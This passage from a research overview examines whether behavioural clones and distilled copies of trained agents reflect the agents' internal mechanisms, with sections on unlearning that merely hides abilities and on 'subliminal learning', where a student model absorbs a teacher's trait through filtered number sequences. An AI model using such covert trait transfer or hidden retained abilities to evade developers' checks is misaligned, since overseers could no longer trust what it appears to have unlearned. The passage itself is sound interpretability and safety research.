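| After $A_2$ with reward | 0.63 | 0.20 |

The Bayesian learner learns exactly as much from a failure of $A_1$ as from a success of $A_2$, whereas a failure only moves the model-free learner's value towards zero, which means indifference. The one-unit network fitted to a monkey's choices had the model-free pattern, but it also had features that none of the standard models had, such as a learning rate that depended on the current preference.

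A small copy can also suggest a rule that people can write down and test. In a two-unit network fitted to a monkey, the value of an unrewarded action drifted towards the value of the other action:

$$Q(a) \leftarrow Q(a) + \alpha_0\big(Q(\bar a) - Q(a)\big)$$

Here $a$ is the chosen action, $\bar a$ the other one, and $\alpha_0$ the speed of the drift. Under the usual rule, $Q(a)$ falls towards zero, so repeated failures eventually make the monkey prefer the other action if that has a positive value. Under the new rule, repeated failures only make the monkey indifferent between the two. A standard model with this rule added predicted the monkey's choices better than models with conventional forgetting, and nearly as well as the network. The researchers then had a readable formula and no longer needed the network. Replacing the network with a formula is the best answer to the objection about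 opacity, but it works only if the behaviour is simple enough.

To check whether the method finds the right rule, Ji-An and colleagues simulated Bayesian and reinforcement-learning agents, whose internal computations they knew, and fitted tiny networks to the agents' choices. The networks predicted the choices as well as the models that had generated them, and the best network had as many units as the true model had changing variables. This tests the method directly against known internals, but only for agents that track very few quantities. For a larger agent, the number of units indicates how much of the past a predictor needs, but the agent may also track many things that never affect its choices.

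Their one test on a trained artificial agent did not use a tiny copy. The agent was a recurrent network trained by meta-reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights over many episodes until the network can adapt to a new episode using only its memory, with its weights fixed. In this task, each action usually leads to one of two states and occasionally to the other, and the chance of reward depends on the state. Earlier work had examined how often such agents repeat a choice after each kind of outcome and concluded that they use model-based reinforcement learning. This means learning a value for each state and using the known transitions to work out which action is more likely to lead to the better state.

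Ji-An and colleagues plotted the agent's own log odds against their changes, and did the same for three standard models fitted to its behaviour. The agent's plot resembled that of a Bayesian learner with one variable, and not those of the two model-based learners. But it differed slightly from exact Bayesian inference. A Bayesian learner's current preference and the latest outcome determine its next preference, whereas the same preference and outcome could lead to a range of changes in the agent, which appeared in the plot as parallel lines. Ji-An and colleagues attribute this spread to how the agent represents earlier inputs. Before training had converged, the agent's behaviour resembled none of the known models.

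This result corrects an earlier explanation of an artificial agent. It comes from the agent's own output probabilities, so it doesn't depend on a copy being faithful, but it also isn't evidence that a tiny copy of such an agent would reveal its strategy. The parallel lines imply that a one-unit copy could not be exact, because a given value of its unit and a given outcome would always produce the same change. Fitting copies with one, two and three units would show how many more variables the agent's behaviour requires, but not whether the agent's activations contain them.

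### Copies that compare situations with examples

Tiny networks suit tasks with few possible inputs. A copy of an agent that plays video games from images needs a large network to process the pixels, but a researcher can still make the copy's last steps readable. In *ProtoX* (Ragodos, Lin and colleagues, 2022), the copy chooses an action by comparing the current frames with a small set of stored examples, called prototypes.

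An image network first turns the current frames into a list of numbers, and a further layer adjusts it. The copy then measures the distance from this list to that of each prototype $p_k$ and converts it into a similarity between 0 and 1. The evidence for action $a$ is a weighted sum of these similarities:

$$e^a(s) = \sum_k w_k^a \exp\big(-\beta\,\|z(s) - p_k\|\big)$$

Here $z(s)$ is the processed image, $w_k^a$ is how strongly prototype $k$ supports action $a$, and $\beta$ sets how fast similarity falls with distance. The copy predicts the action with the most evidence. Periodically during training, each prototype moves to the nearest real example in the data, so a person can look at that example. When Mario stands in front of a pipe, for example, the copy might predict a jump because the scene resembles stored scenes with a pipe, a hole and a brick to hit from below.

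Ragodos and colleagues trained ProtoX on 30,000 recorded steps per game and tested it on another 10,000. They compared it with an ordinary clone, which uses a standard image network and has no prototypes, and with VIPER, a method that copies an agent into a decision tree. They also measured agreement at "flip points", where the agent's action differs from its previous one, so a predictor that always repeats the last action would score zero. Each cell in the table gives agreement on all test states, then agreement at flip points.

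| Game | Ordinary clone | ProtoX | VIPER's tree | Prototypes in ProtoX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 95% / 80% | 95% / 84% | 45% / 44% | 33 |
| Seaquest | 98% / 99% | 96% / 87% | 31% / 24% | 42 |
| Super Mario, level 1-1 | 99% / 97% | 93% / 94% | – | 17 |
| Super Mario, level 8-3 | 99% / 99% | 95% / 89% | – | 12 |

Across all test states, the prototypes lower agreement with the agent by three percentage points on average. The drop is larger in the first Mario level, where disagreements rise from 1% of states to 7%. At flip points in Seaquest, where a person is most likely to want an explanation, ProtoX disagrees with the agent 13% of the time, compared with 1% for the ordinary clone.

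Ragodos and colleagues acknowledge that users need to know the game to understand a prototype, and that some prototypes may be redundant. They also describe how the Seaquest agent shoots at enemies before they appear on the screen, so the copy learns prototypes in which the agent appears to fire at nothing. A user can't tell from these prototypes that the agent is anticipating an enemy. Only the last steps of ProtoX are readable, because the similarity scores come from a deep network that is no easier to read than the agent's.

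One of their demonstrations shows the danger of attributing the copy's computations to the agent. They trained a Mario agent that never jumps and so always runs into the first enemy. ProtoX matched the fatal scene to a prototype from the start of the level, where the path is clear. To find out why, they covered parts of the prototype and measured how much the similarity changed. Only the sky seemed to matter, and they concluded that the agent failed because it looked only at the sky. But they had covered parts of the copy's prototype, not the agent's input. An agent that never jumps provides no examples in which the enemy changes the action, so the copy doesn't need to use the enemy to predict the agent's actions, whether or not the agent detects it. They could have tested their conclusion directly by covering the sky in the agent's own input. ProtoX uses only recorded observations and actions,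 so it does not check its explanations against the agent's internals.

### Decision trees and programs

VIPER's scores in that comparison are surprisingly low for a method that people use because its results are readable. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced it in 2018. After fitting a first tree to the agent's recorded actions, the method lets the tree act, records which action the agent would have taken in each state the tree reached, adds these examples to the data and fits a new tree. It also gives each state a weight:

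$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

Each state counts in proportion to how much reward the worst possible action would lose there. If the agent expects a reward of 10 in each of two states, and the worst action would reduce it to 2 in one and 9.8 in the other, the first state counts 40 times as much. A small tree therefore uses its branches on states where mistakes would lose the most reward. This helps it perform well but may reduce its agreement with the agent in other states.

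Ragodos and colleagues limited the trees to ten levels, but the trees still had thousands of nodes. Allowing deeper trees raised agreement by less than three percentage points. But VIPER cannot use images directly, so the researchers gave it features such as the ball's coordinates, while the other copies received the images. If the features left out something the agent relied on, no tree could have made up for it. Trees can reach high agreement, since Bewley's largest ones matched almost every action of a driving policy. The 45% agreement in Pong may be due to the chosen features, and perhaps also to the game's controls, since some buttons have the same effect.

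A larger comparison suggests that no single form of copy is best. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) produced about 40,000 copies of trained agents. The copies were linear formulas, small neural networks, ordinary decision trees and "oblique" trees, in which a branch can test a weighted sum of several features. To compare readability without asking people, they rewrote each copy as a plain Python program that does one operation after another. They used the program's size as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy, and the time it takes to compute one action as a proxy for the effort of working out one decision by hand.

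Trees were more readable than neural networks when readability was measured by computing time, because each decision follows only one path through the tree. When it was measured by program size, a neural network could be more readable than a tree with a similar number of parameters. The best compromise between readability and reward was a neural network in a moon-landing task and a tree in Pong. None of the copies reached the score that Kohler and colleagues counted as solving Seaquest, a game whose state has 180 features.

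Kohler and colleagues also found that letting the copy act during training, as VIPER does, gave more reward than behavioural cloning. They report rewards but not agreement, so their results show how much readability reduces a copy's performance as a replacement for the agent, but not how much it reduces the copy's accuracy as an explanation. They did not compare the programs with the agents' internal computations, so the steps a person can follow in a program may not be steps the agent takes.

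### One clone for each behaviour

People often describe an agent's actions as part of a longer behaviour, such as "it is going up for oxygen". In *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025) use clones to assign single actions to such behaviours. A transformer converts recorded sequences of states and actions into codes from a small vocabulary. A second step groups codes that often follow one another or have similar representations, and each group counts as a behaviour. The researchers found ten behaviours in Seaquest, ten in a simulated running animal and twelve in a maze with lava, and named them by looking at examples.

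They then trained one clone $M_k$ on the segments that belong to each behaviour $k$, and a separate policy $\pi$ on all the data. To explain what the policy does in state $s$, they select the behaviour whose clone best predicts it:

$$k^* = \arg\min_k \Big(-\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\log M_k(a\mid s)\Big)$$

The method attributes an action to the behaviour whose clone has the lowest loss, even when another clone fits almost as well or none fits well. Suppose the policy gives firing a probability of 0.8 and moving up 0.2. A clone for "shooting" predicts 0.9 and 0.1, and a clone for "patrolling" predicts 0.7 and 0.3. Their losses are 0.545 and 0.526, so the method attributes the action to patrolling. Each clone was also trained only on the states in its own segments, so its predictions in other states may be arbitrary. Reporting the lowest loss and its gap to the second-lowest would reveal some of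 these cases.

Some of the groups are easy to recognise, such as "moving left" or "filling oxygen", but several have names like "exploration variety" or "transition stage", and Rishav and colleagues admit that they could not always tell what a group meant. The published formula for the grouping may also contain a misprint, because one term favours codes that are far apart, although the stated aim is to group similar ones.

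They describe the attributions as highly accurate but give only examples, with no accuracy figure. They also suggest that an attribution indicates where in the data the policy learned an action, but similar outputs are weak evidence for that. A stronger test would be to remove the segments for one behaviour, retrain the policy and see whether the action disappears. Their method compares only outputs, so it also does not show whether the policy has any internal state that corresponds to a behaviour.

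### Learning from many agents at once

Each copy of an artificial agent in the previous examples describes one policy. ToMnet learns from a population of agents, so that it can predict a new agent's behaviour from a few episodes. Rabinowitz and colleagues point out that people understand one another without knowing anything about each other's neurons. They consider a model of an agent good if it helps with prediction and planning, even if it doesn't match how the agent works internally.

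The character net turns each past episode into a list of numbers and adds the lists up. The sum, called the agent's embedding, is what ToMnet uses to distinguish one agent from another. How much it infers from an episode depends on the agents in its training data. In the simplest experiment, each agent had fixed probabilities for five actions, and ToMnet's predictions came close to the mathematically best ones. For agents drawn from a symmetric Dirichlet distribution with parameter $\alpha$, the best estimate for an action that occurred $n_a$ times in $N$ observations is

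$$\frac{\alpha + n_a}{5\alpha + N}$$

Before any observation, each action has a probability of 20%. If the agents in the population nearly always repeat one action ($\alpha = 0.01$), seeing an agent go left once raises the estimate for left to 96%. If the agents are much more random ($\alpha = 3$), it rises only to 25%. ToMnet therefore predicted less accurately when Rabinowitz and colleagues tested it on a different population from the one used in training. An agent unlike any in the training data would get a description that fits the training agents.

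In a later experiment, the agents were neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. Some could not see the maze, some saw a window of five by five squares but had no memory, and some had both the window and a memory. Each had a favourite among four objects. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained ToMnet on 120 of these agents and tested it on 120 new ones. They found no structure in the embeddings at first. They then added a penalty that limits how much information an embedding can carry, and two of its dimensions separated the three types of agent while two others separated their favourite objects.

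The researchers also learned something new from the embeddings. The sighted agents without memory fell into two groups, and ToMnet's predictions showed that one group explored the maze by following the wall on the right and the other by following the wall on the left. Anyone can confirm this by watching the agents, and no one had to read ToMnet's weights to discover it. More recently, Ji-An and colleagues used a similar idea to make up for a shortage of data. They trained a large network on many animals, with an embedding for each, and then trained a tiny network to match the large network's probabilities for one animal. In one task, the tiny network needed 350 trials from an animal to outperform the best standard model, compared with 3,000 without the large network's help.

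The best-known test of ToMnet adapts an experiment from child psychology, the Sally-Anne test. A child watches Sally leave an object in one place. Somebody moves it while she is away, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it. In the maze version, an agent sees its favourite object but must visit another square before collecting it. When the agent reaches that square, the objects may swap places. If the square is far enough away, the agent cannot see the swap. ToMnet sees the whole maze and has to predict whether the agent will turn back towards the object's old location.

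Rabinowitz and colleagues measured how much a swap reduced the agent's probability of turning back, and compared this with ToMnet's prediction. The probability dropped sharply when the swap happened within two squares of the agent, but the agent's policy did not change when the swap was farther away. ToMnet predicted this difference. In a wider set of mazes, it separated the two cases less sharply, because it predicted that distant swaps would have some effect on the agent's next action. Its predictions followed much the same pattern even when its training data contained no swaps.

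This test measures counterfactual agreement, at least for swaps, so it is stronger than a comparison of actions in ordinary episodes. But it doesn't show that ToMnet represents beliefs, because a predictor that gave less weight to distant changes in the maze might produce much of the same pattern.

In a final experiment, Rabinowitz and colleagues gave the agents an extra output that reported, from their memory, where each object probably was. ToMnet learned to predict these reports, including the false ones, from behaviour alone. Of the methods for copying trained agents described here, this is the only one whose predictions the researchers compared with a read-out of the agents' memory. However, ToMnet needed the reports as training labels, so the researchers first needed access to the agents' internals. The reports also did not influence the agents' actions, so, like a probe's output, they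 show only what can be decoded from the memory.

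## Can two networks choose the same actions by different computations?

Suppose an agent is in one cell of a seven-cell corridor, numbered 1 to 7 from left to right, and the exit is in another. The agent observes both cell numbers and moves one cell left or right. If the exit was in cell 7 in every recorded episode, the record contains only six cases, one for each other cell where the agent could be, and the agent moved right in all of them. A copy can fit these cases either by moving towards the exit or by always moving right, and nothing in the record favours either rule.

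If the exit can be anywhere except the agent's own position, there are 42 possible pairs of position and exit. The two rules agree on the 21 pairs in which the exit is to the agent's right and disagree on the other 21. The record does not specify the action for 36 of the pairs, so $2^{36}$, or about 69 billion, functions match all six recorded cases. Recording the agent's actions on those 36 pairs would rule out all but one of these functions.

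Knowing the agent's action for every input wouldn't tell us how the agent computes it. One program could store a table of 42 entries and look up the action for each pair. Another could compare the two numbers, moving right if the exit's number is larger and left otherwise. Both programs return the same action for all 42 pairs, so we can't tell them apart by testing inputs and outputs, but we can by damaging them. If someone erases one entry of the table, the first program fails on one pair. If the part of the second program that reads the exit's number gets stuck at 7, it chooses the wrong action for 15 pairs.

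The second program is also easier to modify. If the corridor gains an eighth cell, its comparison still works, but the first program's table needs 14 new entries. To make the agent move away from the exit, a programmer would reverse one comparison in the second program or rewrite all 42 entries in the first.

The philosopher Ned Block argued in his 1981 paper "Psychologism and Behaviorism" that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the process that produces it. He imagined a machine that uses a lookup table of every sensible conversation of a certain length. Whenever a person types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. Block argued that the machine would pass a conversational test of intelligence but would not be intelligent, because it only retrieves what its programmers worked out in advance.

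Nobody could build such a machine, because there are far too many conversations to store, but Block's argument only needs it to be possible in principle. The storage limit does matter for real networks. A table for the corridor is tiny, but no network could store a separate action for every possible screen of an Atari game, so an agent that plays well must use a more compact method. This rules out a lookup table, the most extreme alternative to the agent's mechanism, but there may still be several compact methods.

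### Two ways to add on a clock face

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found two algorithms in small transformers trained on modular addition. The networks received two whole numbers from 0 to 58 and had to give the remainder when their sum is divided by 59. A clock does the same with 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Some networks used different algorithms but still answered every pair correctly.

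Both algorithms begin by placing the numbers at equal steps around a circle. The Clock algorithm then adds the angles. On a 12-hour clock, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. They add up to 390°, which is a full turn plus 30°, or 1 o'clock. Because the network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, it has to multiply these coordinates:

$$\cos(u+v) = \cos u\cos v - \sin u\sin v$$

The Pizza algorithm instead takes the point halfway between the two numbers. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle, so the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on. This requires absolute values but no multiplication.

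The two algorithms give different scores to a candidate answer $c$. With $w$ for the angle between neighbouring numbers, the scores on a single circle are:

$$\text{Clock: } \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big) \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

The extra factor in the Pizza score is the midpoint's distance from the centre. On a 12-hour clock, 6 + 7 and 10 + 3 both make 1, but the factor is 0.97 for the first pair and 0.26 for the second, so the correct answer outscores the others by much more for 6 + 7. For opposite numbers, such as 1 and 7, the midpoint is the centre and the algorithm fails. The networks avoid this failure by using several circles that arrange the numbers in different orders, so that numbers opposite each other on one circle are closer together on another.

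Which algorithm a network learned depended on its architecture, and in particular on its attention. Zhong and colleagues compared a network with ordinary attention to one whose attention was fixed at a constant:

| | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Pizza | Clock |
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only three circles | 91.4% | 100% |

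Gradient symmetricity measures how similarly the output responds to small changes in the first and the second number. Distance irrelevance is low when the score of the correct answer depends mainly on the distance between the two numbers, as it does in Pizza. The last row gives the accuracy after Zhong and colleagues removed everything except three circles from the networks' representation of the numbers. As in the corridor, similar damage had different effects on two systems that gave identical answers.

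When they varied the strength of attention between these extremes, the networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks switched at higher strengths. Many networks used neither algorithm. Only 34% of the one-layer networks with perfect validation accuracy arranged the numbers in clean circles, and the rest used lines or more complicated curves.

Zhong and colleagues trained these networks on correct answers rather than on each other's outputs, but the result also applies to behavioural cloning. The Clock network answers every pair correctly, so a clone trained on its answers would receive the same labels as the original networks. If the clone had constant attention, we should expect it to learn Pizza and agree with the Clock network on every pair. Distillation might have a different result, because the two algorithms produce different scores and a copy trained on the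 Clock network's full probabilities would have to reproduce some of that difference.

Later papers dispute how different the two algorithms are. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) proposes that all the architectures compute the same map from a pair of angles to one angle and differ only in their intermediate steps. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that Clock and Pizza networks both use an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. Each group of neurons raises the scores of a set of evenly spaced answers, and only the correct answer gets a large increase from every group.

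Whether two networks share a mechanism therefore depends on how detailed the description is. The abstract description may be true of both networks but leave out what happens when someone removes a circle. A researcher who claims that a copy works like the agent should specify the level of detail at which this is true and which interventions would have the same effect on both.

### Failing to match the teacher's outputs

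Networks trained on modular addition can agree perfectly, but a copy of a larger network often doesn't match the original, even when it has the capacity to. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) studied such copies, called students, and found that their predictions were very different from those of the original networks, called teachers. The students failed to match their teachers even on the data they had trained on, so a lack of examples could not be the whole explanation. The paper traces the problem to optimisation, because weights that would match the teacher exist but training does not find them.

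In one experiment, adding artificial images to the training set for an image classifier made the student agree with its teacher more often but lowered its accuracy on test images. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that distilling language models made students' answers more similar to their teachers' than ordinary fine-tuning did, but this similarity correlated only weakly with how well the students performed.

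A network trained to predict an agent's actions can fail to reproduce the agent's behaviour even if it has the same architecture and inputs. A useful control is to train a newly initialised network with the agent's architecture to predict the agent's actions, and measure how much the two still disagree.

### Circuits in teachers and students

*Distilled Circuits* (Haskins and Adams, 2025) compares the internal parts of language models with those of their compressed copies to find out what survives distillation. Its main pair is GPT-2, which has 12 layers and 124 million parameters, and DistilGPT2, which has 6 layers and 82 million. The models had to continue a number sequence embedded in short phrases, such as "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2". Haskins and Adams measured performance by the logit difference, which is the score of the correct next number minus the score of the last number shown.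 It was 6.12 for GPT-2 and 3.75 for DistilGPT2, which means that GPT-2 assigned the correct number about 455 times the probability of the last number shown, and DistilGPT2 about 43 times.

A circuit is the set of internal parts that a model relies on for a task. To find it, the researchers disabled one part at a time by replacing its activations with averages from scrambled sequences. They kept every part whose removal lowered the logit difference by at least 20%. Each model preserved about 80% of its logit difference when only the circuit was left active, and the difference fell below zero when the circuit was disabled.

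Both circuits contained attention heads (separate units within an attention layer) that detect the numbers, move them to the end of the text and compute the next one. The table shows how much disabling each head reduced the logit difference.

| What the head does | GPT-2 | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Detects repeated or earlier members of the sequence | 27.8% | no such head |
| Detects the numbers | 33.2% | 87.7% |
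| Moves them to the end | 41.6% | 72.8% |
| Finds the next number | 34.9% | 77.6% |

The student therefore kept three of the teacher's functions but relied on each head at least about twice as heavily. It also seems to have merged two of the teacher's feedforward layers into one, and had no counterpart to a layer that pushed GPT-2 towards repeating the last number. Someone who studied only DistilGPT2 could correctly guess that GPT-2 has a head for finding the next number. But they would greatly overestimate the effect of disabling that head and miss the layer that works against the correct answer.

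The student has half as many layers, so some of this reorganisation was unavoidable. A student of GPT-2's full size would show how much of it compression caused, but Haskins and Adams did not include one. They also found that the students in two other pairs relied more on single parts than their teachers did. Disabling a part reduced performance on the number task, on average, 4.0 times as much in DistilGPT2 as in GPT-2, 2.7 times as much in DistilBERT as in its teacher, BERT, and 2.6 times as much in Minitron, a 4-billion-parameter model, as in its teacher, Llama 3.1 8B.

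They also propose a single score for how closely two models' internals align. It matches each part $c_T$ of the teacher to the most similar part $c_S$ of the student and averages over the set $M$ of matched pairs:

$$A = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{(c_T,c_S)\in M} S(c_T,c_S)\,\big(1-|I_T(c_T)-I_S(c_S)|\big)$$

Here $S$ is the similarity of the two parts' activations, and $I$ is a part's influence on the task, scaled so that the most influential part of each model has a value of 1. On the number task, alignment was 0.978 for Llama and Minitron, 0.945 for GPT-2 and DistilGPT2, and 0.887 for BERT and DistilBERT. It was 0.765 for GPT-2 and DistilBERT, an unrelated pair.

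A high alignment score can miss differences between a student and its teacher. Because the influence values are scaled, a student that depends twice as much on every part as its teacher gets the same values. Parts that hardly affect the task in either model also raise the average if their activations are similar. When the sequences used number words instead of digits, GPT-2 ranked the correct word above the wrong one and DistilGPT2 did the opposite, but their alignment was still 0.940.

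Haskins and Adams suggest that Llama and Minitron align so closely because the task is too simple to benefit from more than 4 billion parameters. Another possible explanation is that Minitron began with many of its teacher's layers, since its developers made it by removing layers from Llama and then training what was left.

### What a copy inherits from its starting weights

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, directly tested the effect of a network's starting weights. They trained one language model, the reference, on English and Korean text, and another, the oracle, on English alone. They then trained two students to match the oracle's output probabilities on both languages. One student started from the reference's weights and the other from random weights. Both students' divergence from the oracle fell close to zero, so comparing their outputs would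 hardly have distinguished them.

The researchers then trained both students and the oracle on Korean text for 500 steps. The student that started from the reference model's weights learned Korean quickly, while the one that started from random weights learned about as slowly as the oracle. The same happened when the English was addition and subtraction and the Korean was multiplication and division. Matching the oracle had hidden the old ability without removing it. (Relearning speed is indirect evidence, because the researchers did not identify the weights that stored the ability.)

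In a second experiment, Lee and colleagues reversed the roles. They took models with both abilities and suppressed one using three standard methods for unlearning, which is training meant to make a model lose an ability. The suppressed models soon relearned the ability. But when the researchers trained a randomly initialized network of the same architecture to match a suppressed model's outputs, the new network learned the ability much more slowly, in some cases nearly as slowly as a model that had never seen the unwanted material. The effect was weaker for one method on arithmetic, where the suppression had worked less well.

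This helps developers who want to remove a dangerous ability, but it is a serious limitation for explanation. An agent may have abilities that it doesn't use in any recorded situation, and nothing in its training teaches a fresh copy those abilities. Someone who found no trace of Korean in the copy could not conclude that the agent didn't know Korean. Starting the copy from other weights can cause the opposite error, since the first student kept an ability that its teacher, the oracle, never had.

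A copy can also pick up traits that seem to be absent from its training data. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes their experiment, in which a teacher model is told to love cats and then continues sequences of random numbers. A filter removes every answer that contains anything other than numbers. A student trained on the remaining sequences names cats as its favourite animal more often than it did before training. Cloud and colleagues found the effect when the teacher and student started from the same base model, but not when they started from independent ones.

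Their theory explains why shared weights would matter. Suppose the student has weights $\theta_0$ and the teacher has $\theta_0+\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a small change that includes the fondness for cats. On any input, their outputs differ by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ contains the rate at which each output changes with each weight. A step of gradient descent on the squared difference moves the student's weights in the direction $J^{\top}J\Delta$. Multiplying this by $\Delta$ shows whether the step points towards the teacher:

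$$\Delta^{\top}J^{\top}J\Delta = \|J\Delta\|^2 \ge 0$$

The result is never negative, so a small step cannot point away from the teacher's weights, even if the inputs have nothing to do with cats. The argument fails if the student starts from different weights, because its outputs then respond differently to weight changes.

Later experiments mostly support the idea that shared weights matter, though they are not strictly required. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested transfer between two unrelated models, OLMo and Qwen, in both directions and for three animals. The student named the animal less often in four of the six cases, and the largest increase was 1.3 percentage points. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) did find transfer between different models, but it was much weaker. The models were versions of Pythia,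 a small language model, that differed in their random starting weights, the order of their training data, or both. A run counted as a success if the student gave the animal a higher probability than every control student did.

| What teacher and student share | Successful runs | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| The same trained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
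| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Even the last figure is well above chance, so shared starting weights are not necessary. But they make a large difference, and sharing the whole trained model makes a larger one.

Nief and colleagues doubt that the effect is robust. It depended on the size of the adapter, a small set of extra weights often trained in place of the whole model, and it vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. One student trained on numbers from a teacher that preferred wolves mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% without it. The rate before training was 8.9%. Tang and colleagues found transfer after training all the weights of a Pythia model, so adapters can't fully explain the effect. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*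 (2026) points out that studies of favourite animals can't show whether the student acquires the teacher's preference or only the concept of the animal.

These experiments are about language models, but they suggest how to interpret similarities between any agent and its copy. A copy that starts from the agent's own weights will probably resemble it internally, but much of that resemblance is inherited rather than learned by predicting actions. A researcher who has those weights can also study the agent directly. A copy that starts from random weights has to develop its mechanism from the data, so any internal similarities to the agent are more informative.

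### Look-ahead in a network trained to imitate search

Some tasks may have so few good solutions that a copy develops a mechanism like the original's even when trained from scratch. The best-studied possible example is the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, which learns to imitate a tree search. The network computes its output in a single pass through its layers, so it could in principle rely on patterns in the current position alone.

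Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found that a chess-playing network represents future moves. They used puzzles whose single best line consists of the player's move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move. To see which squares mattered, they changed the position slightly, for example by removing a piece, and recorded the network's activations. They then inserted these activations into a run on the original position, one square at a time. Changing the activations on the square where the player's second move would end had an unusually large effect on the choice of the first move. They also identified attention heads that carry information from that square back to the square of the first move. A simple probe predicted the player's second move with 92% accuracy in positions where the network found a single best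 line.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to the player's third and fourth moves (the fifth and seventh moves of the line, counting the opponent's replies). The network used information about these moves too, although the probe's accuracy was low for the most distant one. One of the heads Jenner and colleagues had found was also important for these later moves. But the effects varied greatly with the type of position, and in some types patching the heads made little difference. Cruz also found signs that the network evaluates more than one line of play. Disrupting the squares that belonged to one line often led the network to choose the first move of another.

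In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) traced computations through a whole Leela network. They trained a simpler substitute for each layer to reproduce its output using a few active features at a time, many of which have a recognisable meaning in chess. This copies the network one layer at a time. They then tested their findings by changing the corresponding activations in the original network, which most studies of copies don't do. In one example, they found the look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had reported and identified more of the steps leading to it.

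However, the network seems to evaluate candidate moves largely in parallel and does not reconstruct the search step by step. Lin and colleagues compared the 100 features with the greatest influence on each of the two most probable moves in a position, and the two sets overlapped by only 7% on average. The network can also make errors that a search would not. In one position, White had an immediate checkmate, which a search would find by trying the move, but the network gave it a probability of only 28.8% and preferred another move at 35.8%. When the researchers suppressed a feature that detects one of White's own pawns, the probability of the checkmate rose to 90.6%. The study covers a single architecture, so other chess networks may work differently.

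It is also unclear how much of the look-ahead comes from imitating search. Leela's search uses a Leela network to decide which moves to explore, so the training labels partly reflect an earlier network's preferences. Comparing Leela with a similar network trained without search would help separate the two influences. The Sokoban agents described earlier learned to plan by trial and error, with no search to imitate, which suggests that the demands of a task can be enough to produce planning. Researchers could also run the same internal tests on the ChessBench copies of Stockfish.

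Even a copy that has learned to look ahead may not choose the move that the search would. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read out the move that the Leela network would choose after each of its layers. They found 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer had the right move but the final output was wrong. Jenner and colleagues' tests still showed look-ahead in these puzzles. The late layers had shifted towards safer moves, and when Sandmann and colleagues counteracted this preference, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles. The search that the network learned to imitate would have given almost all its weight to the correct move in these positions.

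## When does the copy stop agreeing with the agent?

Held-out episodes come from the same source as the training episodes, so a high agreement score on them is weak evidence that the copy will match the agent in unfamiliar situations. If the copy takes control of the task, its own mistakes can lead it into situations the agent never visited. The copy may also rely on a cue that accompanies the agent's choice without influencing it. It will then predict the wrong action wherever the cue no longer accompanies the choice, even if the agent stays in control.

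### Errors that lead to further errors

Suppose a copy takes over from an agent that drives a simulated car. On a bend, it steers slightly too wide and ends up on the verge. The agent never drove there, so the recordings of its driving don't show how it would steer back, and the copy's next action is more likely to be wrong too. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the number of such errors can grow with the square of the length of the task.

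Let $\varepsilon$ be the copy's error rate per step, measured on the states the agent visits. Let $T$ be the number of steps and $J$ the expected total cost, where each step costs between 0 and 1. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the bound as

$$J(G_\omega) \le J(\pi) + T^2\varepsilon$$

The reasoning is simplest for a deterministic agent. Until its first mistake, the copy follows the same path as the agent, so its chance of making a mistake during the episode is at most $T\varepsilon$. After that mistake, the copy may do as badly as possible at every remaining step, of which there are at most $T$.

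For a copy that matches 99.9% of the agent's actions, $\varepsilon$ is 0.001. Over 100 steps, we would expect 0.1 mistakes if mistakes had no further consequences, but the bound allows an extra cost of 10. Over 200 steps, we would expect 0.2 mistakes and the bound allows 40, so doubling the length quadruples the bound. The extra cost can reach $T^2\varepsilon$ only if the mistakes fall at the start of the episode. If they are equally likely at every step, the same reasoning gives a maximum of about 5 over 100 steps.

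Errors can build up to this extent. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen (2006) in which a system predicts each item in a sequence from the previous one. Suppose it errs 0.1% of the time when given the correct previous item. If it has to use its own previous prediction instead, Kääriäinen's formula gives an average of 4.7 mistakes in 100 items.

### DAgger

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. An ordinary clone first performs the task, and the agent supplies the action it would have taken in each state the clone reaches. The researcher adds these pairs to the existing data, trains a new clone on all of it, and repeats. In the driving example, the second round would include views from the verge, labelled with the agent's steering.

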